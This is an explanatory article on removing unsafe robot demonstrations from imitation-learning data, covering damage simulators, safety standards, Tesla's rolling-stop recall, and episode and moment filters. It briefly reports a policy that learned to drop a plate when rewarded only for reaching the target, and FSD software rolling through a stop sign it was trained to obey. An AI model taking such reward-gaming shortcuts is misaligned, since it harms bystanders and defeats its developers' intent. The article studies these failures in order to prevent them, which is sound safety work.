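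Some of the choices can't be made on physical grounds. Every object has the same 100-point scale, so five points of damage to a cheap tumbler count as much as five points to a laptop. The limit of 95 also applies to each object separately, so an episode that takes four points from each of five glasses passes, even though it does 20 points of damage in total. A team that limited total damage to five points would reject it.

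The length of the simulator's time step also matters because the formula subtracts damage at every step. If a team halves the step length without adjusting the rate, the same sustained push does twice the damage.

A team must also decide which objects can lose health. Six objects can in the benchmark's shelving task, but only the robot can in its countertop-wiping task, so an operator would not be penalized for scratching the counter. In all 21 task designs, the expected damage is to household objects, food or the robot, not to people.

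Balaji and colleagues describe their formulas as approximations and say that the calculated damage may differ from real damage. A test on a real robot arm gives some evidence that the numbers are still useful, since the arm behaved more safely with a policy trained on demonstrations that DamageSim had filtered. A real laptop has no health score, so the researchers judged safety in that test themselves by looking for visible harm, such as toppled fragile objects or water on the laptop.

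### Safety standards and the law

Robot safety standards mainly cover harm to people rather than damage to belongings. The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, and its current edition, from 2025, includes guidance from an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066, on how hard a robot may press against each part of the body. The specification limits the force to 140 newtons on the hands and fingers, or 280 newtons for a brief knock, and to 65 newtons on the face. ISO 10218 also limits the robot's speed to 0.25 meters per second when a person controls it manually from close by.

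Recordings are easy to check against limits like these. Closing a drawer at 0.1 meters per second is within the speed limit, while slamming it at 0.6 exceeds the limit even if nothing breaks, so the result doesn't depend on luck. But a limit designed for human hands won't protect a wine glass, which could break at far less than 140 newtons. The speed limit would also reject harmless movements, such as swinging an empty gripper across a clear table, discarding useful data.

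ISO 10218 covers industrial robots, and ISO 13482 covers personal care robots. A team that applies a factory limit to a kitchen robot is making its own judgment about what is unsafe, even if the number comes from an official standard.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation is due to replace an older directive in January 2027. Unlike an ISO standard, it is binding law. Its aims include protecting people and, where appropriate, domestic animals and property. Manufacturers must assess and reduce the risks of their machines. If a machine's behavior evolves through learning, its control system must keep it within its defined task and range of movement. These duties apply to the finished product. They give developers a reason to keep dangerous habits out of the training data, but they don't set a limit on how much force is acceptable in a single demonstration.

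### Written principles and reviewers

Written principles can cover dangers that force sensors don't register, such as leaving a knife where a child can reach it. Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmark, released in 2025, tests how well AI models recognize such dangers, using scenarios generated from real images and hospital injury reports. Its developers also generated sets of rules, called robot constitutions, and had a model use them to judge whether actions were desirable. With the best constitution, the model's answers matched human judgments 84.3% of the time, more often than with no constitution or with rules that people had written.

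That is a good result for rules not tailored to a particular household, but it still leaves disagreement in about one case in six. A filter with the same error rate would make many mistakes in a large dataset. Written rules also tend to leave out amounts. Someone applying "Close drawers gently" has to decide whether 0.2 meters per second is gentle. A rule that gives a speed is easier to apply, but it would set the same limit for a drawer of socks and a drawer of glasses.

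Human reviewers can tell socks from glasses and can recognize a risky action that no rule anticipated. But they can't see force in a video, and they often disagree, which is a further problem when a filter learns from their judgments. They may also share the operators' habits. A reviewer who slams drawers at home might see nothing wrong when an operator does it.

### When almost everyone breaks the rule

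Rolling through stop signs is the best-documented case of a shared habit in training data. Drivers in the United States must stop completely at stop signs, but many only slow down. Tesla has dealt with this habit twice, once as a feature its engineers programmed and once as behavior its software learned from human drivers.

The programmed version came first. In October 2020, Tesla sent a "rolling stop" function to cars testing its Full Self-Driving software, which steers and brakes under the driver's supervision. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which the company filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, describes how it worked. A car could pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour without stopping, but only if

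- the function was switched on in the car's settings,
- the car was approaching an all-way stop at less than 5.6 miles per hour,
- it detected no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists near the intersection,
- visibility was sufficient, and
- every road into the intersection had a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less.

Otherwise the car stopped completely. Compared with a hurried driver, this was a cautious policy.

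Tesla met with NHTSA twice in January 2022 to discuss the function. The day after the second meeting, it decided to recall 53,822 cars. Tesla calls the decision voluntary and says it knew of no crashes, injuries or deaths related to the function. But in its letter to owners, *Important Safety Recall*, it told them their cars had a safety-related defect. According to the recall report, the reason was that entering the intersection without stopping may increase the risk of a collision.

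A criterion based on damage would have passed every rolling stop that Tesla knew about. The legal rule treated the extra risk as a defect before anyone got hurt. The absence of known crashes is weak evidence that the function was safe, because the report doesn't include the number of rolling stops the cars made. Zero crashes in ten million rolling stops would be much stronger evidence of safety than zero in a thousand.

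Tesla fixed the problem with a software update that switched off the function, which was possible because engineers had written a specific function for the behavior.

In August 2023, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, demonstrated version 12 of the company's FSD Beta software on a 45-minute livestreamed drive (Notebookcheck, *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo*, 2023). Musk said that no line of code told the car to stop at stop signs (Kothari, *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk’s FSD V12 Test Drive*, 2023). The software had learned from videos of people driving Teslas. At one stop sign, the car slowed down, drove over the painted line and continued without stopping completely.

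During the drive, Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said that Tesla's data showed only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs. The figure is hard to check because it comes from a spoken remark and depends heavily on the definition of a stop. Most people would say that a driver who slows to half a mile per hour has stopped, but a stricter definition requires the wheels to stand still. The data also comes from Tesla drivers, who may differ from other drivers. The exact number could be well off, but rolling through stop signs is clearly common.

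### Choosing which drivers to copy

Tesla chose which human driving its system would copy. In his biography *Elon Musk*, which Greenspun (2023) quotes at length, Walter Isaacson reports that human labelers, many of them in Buffalo, New York, graded videos of people driving. Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do," and Tesla trained the system on the videos that met that standard. Isaacson gave the same account in an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Walter Isaacson*), describing the idea as picking only "the best humans."

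Using a five-star Uber driver as the standard filters demonstrations by reviewers' judgment, and it can remove a lot of bad driving. But Uber ratings come from passengers, who like a smooth, quick ride, and not from people waiting to cross the street. If nearly everyone rolls through stop signs, most five-star drivers do too, so the standard could leave that habit in the demonstrations.

Stop signs therefore needed separate treatment. On the livestream, as Kothari reports, Musk said that Tesla had artificially trained the system to obey them because regulators insisted. One way to do this would be to select examples in which drivers stopped completely, or to give those examples more weight. If Elluswamy's figure is right, a million recorded approaches to a stop sign contain only 5,000 complete stops. For a policy that copies the frequencies in its data to stop 99% of the time, each of those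 examples would need a weight $w$ such that

$$\frac{0.005\,w}{0.005\,w+0.995}=0.99$$

which gives a $w$ of about 19,700. Even stopping half the time would take a weight of 199.

Weights this large make the policy depend on a small, unusual group of examples. People are more likely to stop completely when another car or a pedestrian is crossing. A policy trained on those examples might learn to stop for traffic rather than for the sign, and still roll through an empty intersection. To teach the legal rule, Tesla would need examples of people who stopped when nobody else was there, and these are presumably even rarer.

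Tesla could find examples of complete stops because it has so much data. According to passages Greenspun quotes, the network didn't work well until it had trained on at least a million video clips, and Tesla had almost two million cars to collect them from. To get a million clips of complete stops alone, it would need 200 million approaches, or about 100 per car. A robotics lab can't collect that much data. If only 0.5% of operators closed drawers gently, a dataset of 1,200 demonstrations would contain about six gentle closings.

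Some automatic filters would make matters worse. Sojib and Begum's, which assumes that most demonstrations are correct, would probably remove the complete stops.

The livestream also suggests that changing the training data may not fully correct a behavior. Musk said Tesla had trained the system to obey stop signs, yet the car rolled through one. A single mistake by a test version doesn't show how often such mistakes happened. But a developer who wants the car to stop completely every time may need a separate safeguard that overrides the learned policy.

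### Should the car stop anyway?

People who want the car to follow the law can point out that those most at risk from rolling stops, such as cyclists at the intersection, never agreed to them. Only the person using the car could choose whether to switch on the rolling-stop function in its settings.

A complete stop also helps protect pedestrians the car's sensors miss. The function required that the car detect no pedestrians, but a child behind a parked van can go undetected. At 5.6 miles per hour, a car travels 2.5 meters every second. Stopping first gives the child more time to come into view and to notice the car.

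On the other hand, a car that drives as people do may be easier for other drivers to predict. If drivers expect the car in front to roll through a stop sign, one that stops completely and waits could surprise them and get hit from behind. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page named after the European rule that allows exemptions for new vehicle technology, makes a broader argument for imitating people. It says the software imitates high-quality, safe human driving, and that qualities such as predictability and respect for traffic rules emerge from this. It concludes that such a system is incompatible with traditional regulations based on fixed rules.

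Predictability is a real safety benefit, but it is a weak argument for rolling through stop signs, and Tesla has a commercial interest in looser rules. A rolling stop that is predictable to the driver behind may be less predictable to a pedestrian, who may be relying on the car to stop. Drivers can learn that self-driving cars always stop, but it is harder for a child or a person with poor eyesight to judge whether an approaching car has detected them. If evidence showed that complete stops caused many rear-end collisions and rolling stops at empty intersections caused almost none, there would be a good case for changing the law.

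The law already makes some exceptions like this. Green Car Reports notes in its article on the recall that several US states let cyclists roll through stop signs, but it knows of no state that lets drivers do so. A bicycle is much lighter than a car, so it endangers other people less. Lawmakers can debate in public whether to let cars roll through too, but a company that copies its customers' driving would make the same change without that debate.

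### Who gets a say

People may also disagree about what counts as unsafe for a household robot. An operator who is behind on a target may want a high force limit so that fewer episodes get rejected, while the robot's owner may want it to work quickly. A roommate cares about the glasses in the drawer, and a regulator cares mostly about injuries.

Each way of defining "unsafe" gives some of these people more influence than others. DamageSim's users, who in practice are developers, usually enter its thresholds. Committees of experts, often including manufacturers, write safety standards. Reviewers work for the company and apply the standard it gives them. The roommate has no direct say in any of this. Law is the main way bystanders' interests are taken into account, but it can be slow. The rolling-stop function was in use for 15 months before Tesla decided to recall it.

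Owners also have more reason to complain about caution than about risk, because they experience the slowness every day. One Tesla owner who commented on Greenspun's post praised the software but said some of its decisions were annoyingly slow or jerky, like those of a 90-year-old. A company that listens mainly to its customers will hear many complaints like this and few from pedestrians.

A reasonable compromise would let owners accept risks to their own property, but not to other people or their belongings. An owner could let the robot be rough with a drawer, for example, but couldn't change the limit on how hard it may press against a guest's hand. This rule is hard to apply to training data because a recording doesn't show who owns the objects in it, and the same policy may later be used in thousands of homes. Developers could train on demonstrations that meet the cautious standard and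 make faster behavior optional, though this would leave them fewer demonstrations to train on.

A team could also make its choice of threshold easier for others to question. In the worked example, it could run the filter at 30 and 35, pick out the episodes that fail at 30 but pass at 35, and show them to people outside the company, including some who would live with the robot but didn't buy it. These people could judge whether the person in the video was being too rough without understanding the formula.

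## Removing unsafe episodes and moments

Once a team can measure harm, it can calculate a safety cost for each demonstration, choose a limit and delete whatever exceeds it. Burnwal and colleagues write the set of episodes to keep as

$$\mathcal{T}_{\text{keep}}=\Big\{\tau : \sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,\hat c(s_t,a_t)\le \hat b\Big\}$$

Here $\hat c$ is the estimated cost of a moment and $\hat b$ is the limit. The policy can then learn from the remaining episodes by ordinary behavior cloning.

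A hard cost limit of 5 keeps an episode with a cost of 4.9 and removes one with a cost of 5.1, although they are nearly the same. Burnwal and colleagues describe an alternative that weights each episode by its estimated cost. The two episodes would then have almost equal influence, but very harmful episodes would also have some influence unless their weight fell to zero.

### Whole episodes or single moments

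Balaji and colleagues tried two filters in OopsieVerse. One is the episode filter with the health limit of 95. The other, a moment filter, deletes only the moments just before harm and keeps the rest of the episode. With $d_t$ for the damage done at step $t$, it keeps a moment if

$$\sum_{k=1}^{N} d_{t+k}\le 5$$

They set $N$ to eight, the number of actions their policy outputs at a time. They train the policy to output the next eight actions at each recorded moment, so the filter removes the moments where one of those actions is damaging.

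Cutting only the unsafe moments keeps much more data than cutting whole episodes. Suppose a 20-second episode contains 1,000 moments, and a single knock does eight points of damage. The episode filter deletes all 1,000 moments, while the moment filter deletes eight.

But the moment filter may remove only the end of a mistake. At 50 moments per second, eight steps last 0.16 seconds, and a drawer moving at 0.6 meters per second travels about 10 centimeters in that time. If the damage happens when the drawer hits its frame, the filter cuts the last 10 centimeters of a 40-centimeter slam and keeps the first 30, so the policy still learns to accelerate the drawer to that speed. At 10 moments per second, eight steps last 0.8 seconds and cover the whole slam. Balaji and colleagues acknowledge that the filter is short-sighted when $N$ is small, but whether a given $N$ is too small depends on the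 recording rate.

The moment filter can also miss slow damage. If an operator presses on an object and does 0.6 points of damage per step, any eight steps add up to only 4.8 points, so the filter keeps every moment. After 100 steps the object has lost 60 points. The episode filter would have deleted that demonstration.

A longer window would remove more of the actions that lead to harm, but also more harmless ones. If an operator carries a jug over a laptop for three seconds before it spills, the window must be at least 150 steps long to remove the decision to take that path. In an episode with several small accidents, windows that long could remove almost the whole episode.

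The moment filter also needs a record of when harm occurred. A simulator can supply a damage value at every step, but recordings from real robots seldom include one. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) reports that no manipulation dataset its researchers knew of had enough information to label single frames or short clips reliably as safe or unsafe. They simulated 5,000 episodes, 88.6% of which contain at least one safety violation. Labeling whole episodes is easier, since a reviewer can see that the laptop got wet without finding the exact frame in which the pour went wrong.

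### The OopsieVerse experiment

Balaji and colleagues compared these filters on five simulated household tasks. For each task, human operators recorded half of the demonstrations with live damage feedback and half without.

| Task | Demonstrations | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Put a box on a shelf | 90 | Knocking over bottles and a wineglass |
| Lift an egg | 90 | Crushing it |
| Add a log to a lit fireplace | 60 | Burning the robot |
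| Pour water into a cup | 60 | Wetting a laptop |
| Wipe a countertop | 60 | Straining the robot by pressing too hard |

These counts add up to 360. Elsewhere the paper gives totals of 90 and 450, but the per-task counts are the most detailed account.

The interface showed a live, shrinking health bar for each object that could be damaged, and it could also tint damaged objects red. Operators could therefore notice harm outside the camera's view, such as a wine bottle falling behind furniture.

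For each task, the researchers trained policies on five sets of data:

- all the demonstrations,
- only those recorded with health bars,
- only those recorded without health bars,
- all the demonstrations after the episode filter, and
- all the demonstrations after the moment filter.

The policies received the robot's joint and gripper readings, along with images that labeled each pixel by object. They did not receive the health values, so a policy could become safer only through the choice of demonstrations. Each policy attempted its task 30 times, with random changes to the objects' positions and sizes.

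Policies trained on all the data, or only on demonstrations recorded without health bars, often completed their tasks, but frequently did so unsafely. For example, the countertop policy trained on all the data had a completion rate of 100% but a safe completion rate of 35%. Recording with health bars, filtering episodes and filtering moments each raised the safe completion rate substantially, with little loss in completion. The paper shows most of the rates only as bars in a chart, so the two filters can't be ranked precisely.

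On the shelving task, filtering also changed where the policy pushed the box. The policy trained without health-bar data or filtering kept pushing it toward fragile objects. After episode filtering, the policy more often pushed it toward a paper bag, away from anything fragile. It still had to push something aside to make room, but it had learned from demonstrations in which people pushed objects that were safe to push.

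### How far to trust the simulated results

If a policy completes 35% of 30 runs safely, its true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 53%. The 35% figure may be rounded or come from a different number of runs, since 35% of 30 is 10.5. Either way, the gap between 35% and 100% is too large to be due to chance.

The countertop result also depends on what the simulator counts as harm. Only the robot can lose health in that task, and with the paper's settings it starts to do so when the sustained force on one of its parts exceeds 70 newtons. Each newton above that removes 0.2 points per step, so pressing with 75 newtons for five steps lowers the robot's health from 100 to 95. The unsafe runs were therefore unsafe because the robot strained itself, and a sturdier robot might have passed more of them. The health limit hardly matters for a wineglass, because one unit of load above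 its threshold of 15 does 100 points of damage in a single step, which destroys it.

Another problem is that DamageSim both selected the demonstrations and scored the policies. If its threshold for an egg is too high, the filter keeps demonstrations that would crack a real egg, and the test then counts the same grip as safe. The experiment shows that filtering by DamageSim's score produces policies that do better on that score, but a different kind of test is needed to establish whether real objects survive.

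Dataset size could also affect the results. The sets recorded with and without health bars contain the same number of episodes, but filtering makes a dataset smaller as well as safer. A useful control would delete as many episodes at random as the filter removes. Random deletion would probably not make the robot gentler, but it would show how much losing data reduces task performance.

Even the health-bar comparison leaves some doubt about what caused the improvement. The paper doesn't report how many operators took part or in what order they recorded the two halves. If they recorded the half without the bars first, practice could explain part of the improvement.

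### The test on a real robot

For the shelving and pouring tasks, Balaji and colleagues moved policies directly from the simulator to a real robot arm. They tested two policies per task, ten times each, and pooled the results. One policy had learned from unfiltered demonstrations recorded without health bars, and the other from episodes that passed the filter.

| Result in 20 trials | Unfiltered, recorded without health bars | Filtered episodes |
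|---|---|---|
| Completed the task | 70% (14 trials) | 75% (15 trials) |
| Completed it safely | 5% (1 trial) | 65% (13 trials) |
| Behaved unsafely | 75% (15 trials) | 15% (3 trials) |

The unfiltered policy damaged or endangered something in 13 of the 14 trials it completed, and the filtered policy did so in two of 15. The paper calls this a 60% reduction in unsafe behavior, but the rate fell by 60 percentage points, which is 80% of the starting rate. If the two policies were equally risky, a difference this large would occur by chance about once in 3,000 experiments.

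The cause of the difference is less certain. The unfiltered policy learned only from people who couldn't see the damage they were doing, while the filtered policy learned from episodes drawn from both halves of the data, including some by people who could see it. The improvement could therefore come from the filter, the health bars or both. Balaji and colleagues write on their project page that the unfiltered policy was trained on all the data, which would make the comparison cleaner, but in the paper they write that it was trained on the set without feedback.

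The simulated experiment included a policy trained on all the data. This policy differed from the filtered ones only in the filtering, and it was also much less safe. Filtering therefore probably explains part of the improvement on the real robot. The researchers could measure how much by running the policy trained on all the data on the same arm.

The researchers judged safety by eye. Toppled bottles and spilled water are easy to see, so large errors in these judgments are unlikely, but a hard squeeze that left no mark would count as safe. They also don't mention blinding the judges to which policy was running, and a judge who hopes a policy will do well may be more forgiving when a bottle wobbles.

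Despite these problems, the test is the best evidence in the study that deleting unsafe episodes can protect real objects.

### Training further with a damage penalty

A damage score can also guide further training. Balaji and colleagues let some policies continue learning by trial and error in the simulator, with a reward for progress and a penalty for damage:

$$r(s_t)=R_{\text{task}}(s_t)-w\,(d_{\text{mech}}+d_{\text{therm}}+d_{\text{fluid}})$$

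The weight $w$ sets how much reward each point of damage cancels out.

For shelving, the researchers started with the policy trained on demonstrations recorded without health bars. This policy turns random numbers into actions. They left it unchanged and trained a second network to pick random numbers that led to less damage. Safe completion rose from 13% to 33%. If each figure comes from 30 runs, safe runs rose from four to ten, and a difference that large would occur by chance about one time in eight.

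The other policy learned to move a glass of water from 50 demonstrations, 25 safe and 25 unsafe. It completed every run, but only 20% of them safely. Further training of the policy itself raised safe completion to 100%.

The starting rate of 20% is surprising, since a policy that copied the frequencies in its data would be safe half the time. One possible reason is that this kind of policy centers its actions on an average. If some people carried water around a laptop and others carried it straight over, the average path could still pass over one corner. The experiment didn't test this explanation, but it shows that a dataset with 50% safe demonstrations won't necessarily produce a robot that is safe 50% of the time.

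The tasks were different, so these results don't show that changing the whole policy works better than choosing its random numbers. The water policy had an easier job, with the glass already in its gripper and only three directions of movement to control.

The main drawback of a damage penalty is that the robot has to cause damage to learn from it. This does no real harm in a simulator, but few people would let a robot practice this way around their belongings. Trial and error can also produce unsafe shortcuts. Balaji and colleagues trained a policy from scratch to put down a plate, with no human demonstrations. When the policy was rewarded only for getting the plate to its target, it learned to drop the plate. With the damage penalty, it put the plate down safely more than 80% of the time.

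### How much data survives

Deleting episodes is simpler than further training, but it leaves less data to learn from. *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) compares a policy cloned from all the episodes for each task with one cloned only from those within the cost limit. The tasks are simulated and include steering a small robot around hazards and driving a car. In the table, a reward of 1 equals the highest in the task's data, and a cost above 1 exceeds the limit.

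| Group of tasks | Reward, all episodes | Reward, safe only | Cost, all episodes | Cost, safe only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety Gymnasium (robot control) | 0.34 | 0.27 | 2.30 | 0.60 |
| Bullet Safety Gym (robot control) | 0.57 | 0.48 | 3.35 | 0.84 |
| MetaDrive (driving) | 0.49 | 0.20 | 2.09 | 1.20 |

Removing unsafe episodes lowered the average cost in all three groups, but it also lowered the reward, most of all in driving. *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024) also found that the resulting policies were safe but earned relatively low rewards.

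Deleting unsafe episodes can make a policy less safe. In one driving task, the cost rose from 1.80 to 3.25 after they were removed, which kept the driving average above the limit. Liu and colleagues don't explain this result, but a likely reason is that the remaining episodes covered fewer situations, so the car had less guidance once it drifted away from those situations.

These results come from tasks simpler than pouring water or shelving boxes, and trained programs, not people, generated the episodes. So they are better evidence of a general risk than of how much performance a household robot would lose.

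*Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compared policies cloned from five sets of episodes: all of them, safe ones, high-cost ones, ones near the cost limit, and ones with close to the best reward available at their cost. Only the policy cloned from safe episodes was safe on every task. The poor result for episodes near the limit suggests leaving a margin, because a small error can push a policy that copies barely acceptable behavior over the limit. If a robot must keep every object above 95, its developers might keep only demonstrations in which every object stays above 98, though a stricter limit deletes more data.

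Filtering may leave too few episodes when safe ones are very rare. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that its method, which also filters out episodes, may perform worse in that case.

Filtering for safety can remove most episodes even when all of them reach the goal. *DiscoDemo* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) trained programs in a simulator to produce demonstrations for a robot arm, then deleted successful episodes with too much unintended contact, too much force during insertion or too much movement of the container. Without a safety penalty in training, 31% of successful episodes passed the filter for putting a banana in a bowl, and 24% for fitting a peg into a board. With the penalty, the shares rose to 50% and 46%.

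| How they made the dataset | Unintended contact, banana (newton-seconds) | Unintended contact, peg (newton-seconds) | Movement of the board, peg (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, no filter | 21.3 | 73.0 | 10.5 |
| Penalty only | 15.1 | 22.9 | 13.1 |
| Filter only | 8.1 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Penalty and filter | 6.8 | 1.2 | 5.9 |

The filter reduced contact more than the penalty did, because a program may still make contact if the reward for finishing the task outweighs the penalty. On the peg task, combining the two reduced contact further than the filter alone, but the board moved more. A team that cared more about keeping the board still would prefer the filter alone. Park and colleagues measured contact and board movement in the demonstrations. They also tested how often the trained robot succeeded, but not how much harmful contact it made.

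Replacing deleted episodes takes much longer when people have to record them than when a program can generate them. If 24% of successful episodes pass, a team that wants 3,000 has to record 12,500. At 34 seconds per episode, as in the earlier drawer example, that takes 118 hours instead of 28. Human operators would probably pass more often than a program whose training didn't encourage caution, but a company that deletes three episodes in four has a strong reason to prevent unsafe ones or loosen its limit.

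### Losing the recoveries

Some unsafe episodes show the operator recovering from a bad situation. For example, an operator might knock a wine bottle, damage it slightly, then catch it before it falls and finish the task. An episode filter deletes the catch along with the knock. If the robot later bumps a bottle, it may have no example of what to do next.

A filter that removes individual moments can delete the moment when an operator knocks a jug but keep the moment when they catch it. It works less well if damage continues after the mistake, as when spilled water stays on a laptop. The filter may then delete the moments when the operator pulls the jug away, because they come just before more damage.

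The safety criterion also affects which data the filter removes. A filter based on damage keeps near misses, which can contain good recoveries. A rule against carrying liquids over electronics would delete an entire episode in which a jug passed over a laptop, even if the operator noticed the danger and moved the jug away. The best filter for a cloned policy would remove the actions that led into danger and keep those that led out of it. A safety score based only on the robot's position can't distinguish them, because the jug is over the laptop in both cases.

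Park and colleagues' results suggest that corrections can improve a policy even after it has trained on a varied set of safe demonstrations. They added corrections in two ways, and both raised the success rate further. In one, a simulated teacher showed the right action in situations the trained policy had reached. In the other, they disturbed the teacher's actions and recorded how it recovered.

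### Synthesized bad driving at Waymo

The self-driving company Waymo had about 60 days of expert driving data that, like a well-filtered dataset, lacked examples of recovery. *Learning to Drive* (2018) explains that Waymo didn't want its drivers to get into near-collisions or climb curbs just to record how to recover.

Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, created those situations artificially. They took a recorded stretch of driving, shifted the car's position near the middle by up to half a meter in each direction, and turned the car by up to 60 degrees. They then fitted a smooth path with the same start and end as the original, so that the car returned to its lane. On some of the new paths the car hit other vehicles or left the road, and the researchers deliberately kept those paths.

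Plain cloning would teach a car to copy those collisions. To avoid this, the researchers gave each altered example a tenth of the weight of a real one and added penalties for bad outcomes. The collision penalty was

$$L_{\text{collision}}=\frac{1}{WH}\sum_{x,y}B_k(x,y)\,O_k(x,y)$$

This formula divides a top-down view into $W\times H$ cells. $B_k(x,y)$ is the model's estimate of how likely its car is to occupy a cell $k$ steps from now, and $O_k(x,y)$ is 1 if another road user is there and 0 if not. The penalty grows when the model plans to drive where someone else will be. A similar term penalizes leaving the road. In the final version, the researchers also switched off the imitation loss for a random half of the examples, so the model learned from those examples only through the other terms.

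They then started a simulated car away from the center of its lane in 20 different ways. The plainly cloned model never recovered. Adding the altered examples raised the recovery rate to half, and the final model recovered every time. When a parked car partly blocked the road, the final model hit it in 10% of runs, and the earlier versions hit it in about half.

The plainly cloned model predicted the experts' recorded paths more accurately than the final model, even though it drove worse. Its failures also show the limits of filtering, because its training data contained little bad driving to delete.

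Waymo tested the final model in a minivan on a private track but did not replace its main planning software with it. The method also relied on a simplified map of the road, where the researchers could easily change the car's position. Altering a recording of someone pouring water is harder, because the water, camera images and contact forces would all have to change too.

### Pushing the demonstrator toward danger

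A team can instead get people to demonstrate recoveries. In *SAFE-GIL*, Ciftci, Chiu and colleagues (2024) disturbed a robot while an expert controlled it, so that the expert had to steer it away from danger.

Their method first calculates how dangerous each situation is. It assumes that the expert steers as well as possible while the disturbance pushes as harmfully as possible, and works out how close the robot will come to failure. If the robot will fail even with perfect steering, escape is impossible. At each step, the method picks the disturbance $d^*(x)$ that pushes the robot toward more dangerous situations and adds it to the expert's action $\pi^*(x)$:

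$$\pi^G(x)=\pi^*(x)+d^*(x)$$

The robot carries out the combined action $\pi^G(x)$, but the dataset stores only the expert's part. If the disturbance turns the robot left toward a wall and the expert steers right, the policy learns to steer right near that wall. The method randomly varies the disturbance's maximum strength, which gives a wider range of situations and avoids pushing the robot to the edge at every step.

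In a simulation of a wheeled robot avoiding obstacles, stronger disturbances led to safer policies. When disturbances were limited to 20% of the robot's maximum turning rate, the trained policy collided in 19% of runs. At 60%, it collided in 7%, though its safe runs scored about 6% worse on the expert's own performance measure. Random disturbances did not improve safety, so the direction of the disturbance mattered.

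Ciftci and colleagues also tested a small drone, using demonstrations from a human pilot. They flew each trained policy five times through each of four obstacle layouts. The policy trained with ordinary cloning crashed in 11 of 20 flights, with crash rates from 20% to 80% depending on the layout. The policy trained with disturbances never crashed. That is a large improvement, but 20 flights are too few to show that crashes are impossible, since a policy that crashes one time in ten would still have about a 12% chance of completing all 20.

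To apply this method to housework, developers would need a model of how the robot moves and a definition of failure, and a jug of water near a laptop is harder to model than a drone near a pole. The operator also has to be able to overcome the push. Ciftci and colleagues found that pushing too hard can create situations the expert can't recover from, and they recommend limiting the push to 20–30% of the available control. A team could record the riskiest recoveries in a simulator, where failures cause no physical damage.

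The resulting demonstrations deliberately bring the robot closer to obstacles, so a filter that penalizes closeness would delete the recoveries the team meant to collect.

Using disturbances to collect recoveries also requires a robot under the operator's control. Bahety, Balaji and colleagues (2025) point out in *SafeMimic* that this doesn't work for videos of people doing tasks with their own hands. Their robot learns from one such video by trying similar actions, after a model trained in simulation predicts which ones are unsafe. If it finds no safe way forward, it backs up and tries something else. Companies that film workers instead of having them operate robots may therefore get cheaper demonstrations but lose the ability to collect recoveries using disturbances.

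## Why general quality scores can keep unsafe shortcuts

Filtering by safety cost requires a record of harm, which most robot datasets lack. A team without one can still rate its demonstrations with an automatic quality score, which measures how tidy they are or how they affect the trained policy. Companies and labs already use such scores. *CuraEval* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that one robot-data pipeline uses measures of jerkiness and spectral power, and that another sorts T-shirt-folding demonstrations into quality tiers by duration.

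None of the common scores measures harm, so a fast, smooth and successful demonstration could score highly even if it breaks something. This is an inference from how the scores work. Nobody appears to have published a direct test, which would score demonstrations with known damage, such as those from OopsieVerse, and count the unsafe episodes each score keeps. Park and colleagues provide indirect support, as they added a separate safety check because even successful episodes can involve unintended contact or excessive force.

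### Smoothness scores

The cheapest scores use only the movement of the robot's hand. Bassi (2026), in *Smoothness Ranks Skill, Not Success*, compares four of them, and in each case a lower number means a better demonstration:

- Mean jerk is the average rate at which the hand's acceleration changes.
- Path length is the total distance the hand travels.
- Spectral arc length splits the hand's speed over time into frequencies and measures the length of the resulting curve. One steady reach gives a short curve, and many small hesitations give a long one.
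- Trajectory-envelope distance cuts the recording wherever the gripper opens or closes, fits a smooth curve to each piece, and averages the gap between the curve and the real movement.

These scores can favor a demonstration in which someone slams a drawer, because they are based on the idea that skilled operators move in a few confident strokes, and a slam takes only one.

Mean jerk is the most likely of the four to flag a slam. Making the same movement six times faster multiplies the jerk by 6³, or 216, so closing a drawer at 0.6 meters per second should score much worse than closing it at 0.1. Mean jerk penalizes fast, deliberate movements as well as shaky ones, which is a common criticism of it but could be an advantage in a safety filter. However, tremor can hide the effect of speed. When Bassi added the same small jitter to a simulated movement and to a copy at half the speed, their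 mean jerk barely differed. Mean jerk also wouldn't flag someone who carries a jug steadily over a laptop or leans slowly on a jammed drawer.

### The spectral score

In *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning*, Sojib, Arthanat and Begum (2026) propose a score based on power spectral density, which describes how much of a signal's power lies at each frequency. The score is the total power across all frequencies in the hand's position over time. They expect shaky movements to add power at high frequencies, so they keep the demonstrations with the lowest scores. By design, the score does not measure whether the task succeeded, and they acknowledge that a smooth but failed demonstration can pass.

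Xu and colleagues show that this total doesn't measure smoothness. Let $x(t)$ be one coordinate of the hand's position at sample $t$ of an episode with $T$ samples. The strength of frequency $k$ is

$$X(k)=\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}x(t)\,e^{-2\pi i kt/T}$$

Squaring its size and adding over all frequencies gives

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}|X(k)|^2=\sum_{t,s}x(t)\,x(s)\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}e^{-2\pi i k(t-s)/T}$$

The inner sum is $T$ when $t$ and $s$ are the same sample. For any other pair the waves cancel out and it is zero, so only the squares of single positions remain. Adding the three coordinates, with $\lVert x(t)\rVert$ for the hand's distance from the origin, gives the score

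$$W=T\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\lVert x(t)\rVert^2=T^2\times\text{(mean squared position)}$$

Shuffling the positions into a random order would leave this number unchanged, so it can't distinguish a smooth path from a jerky one.

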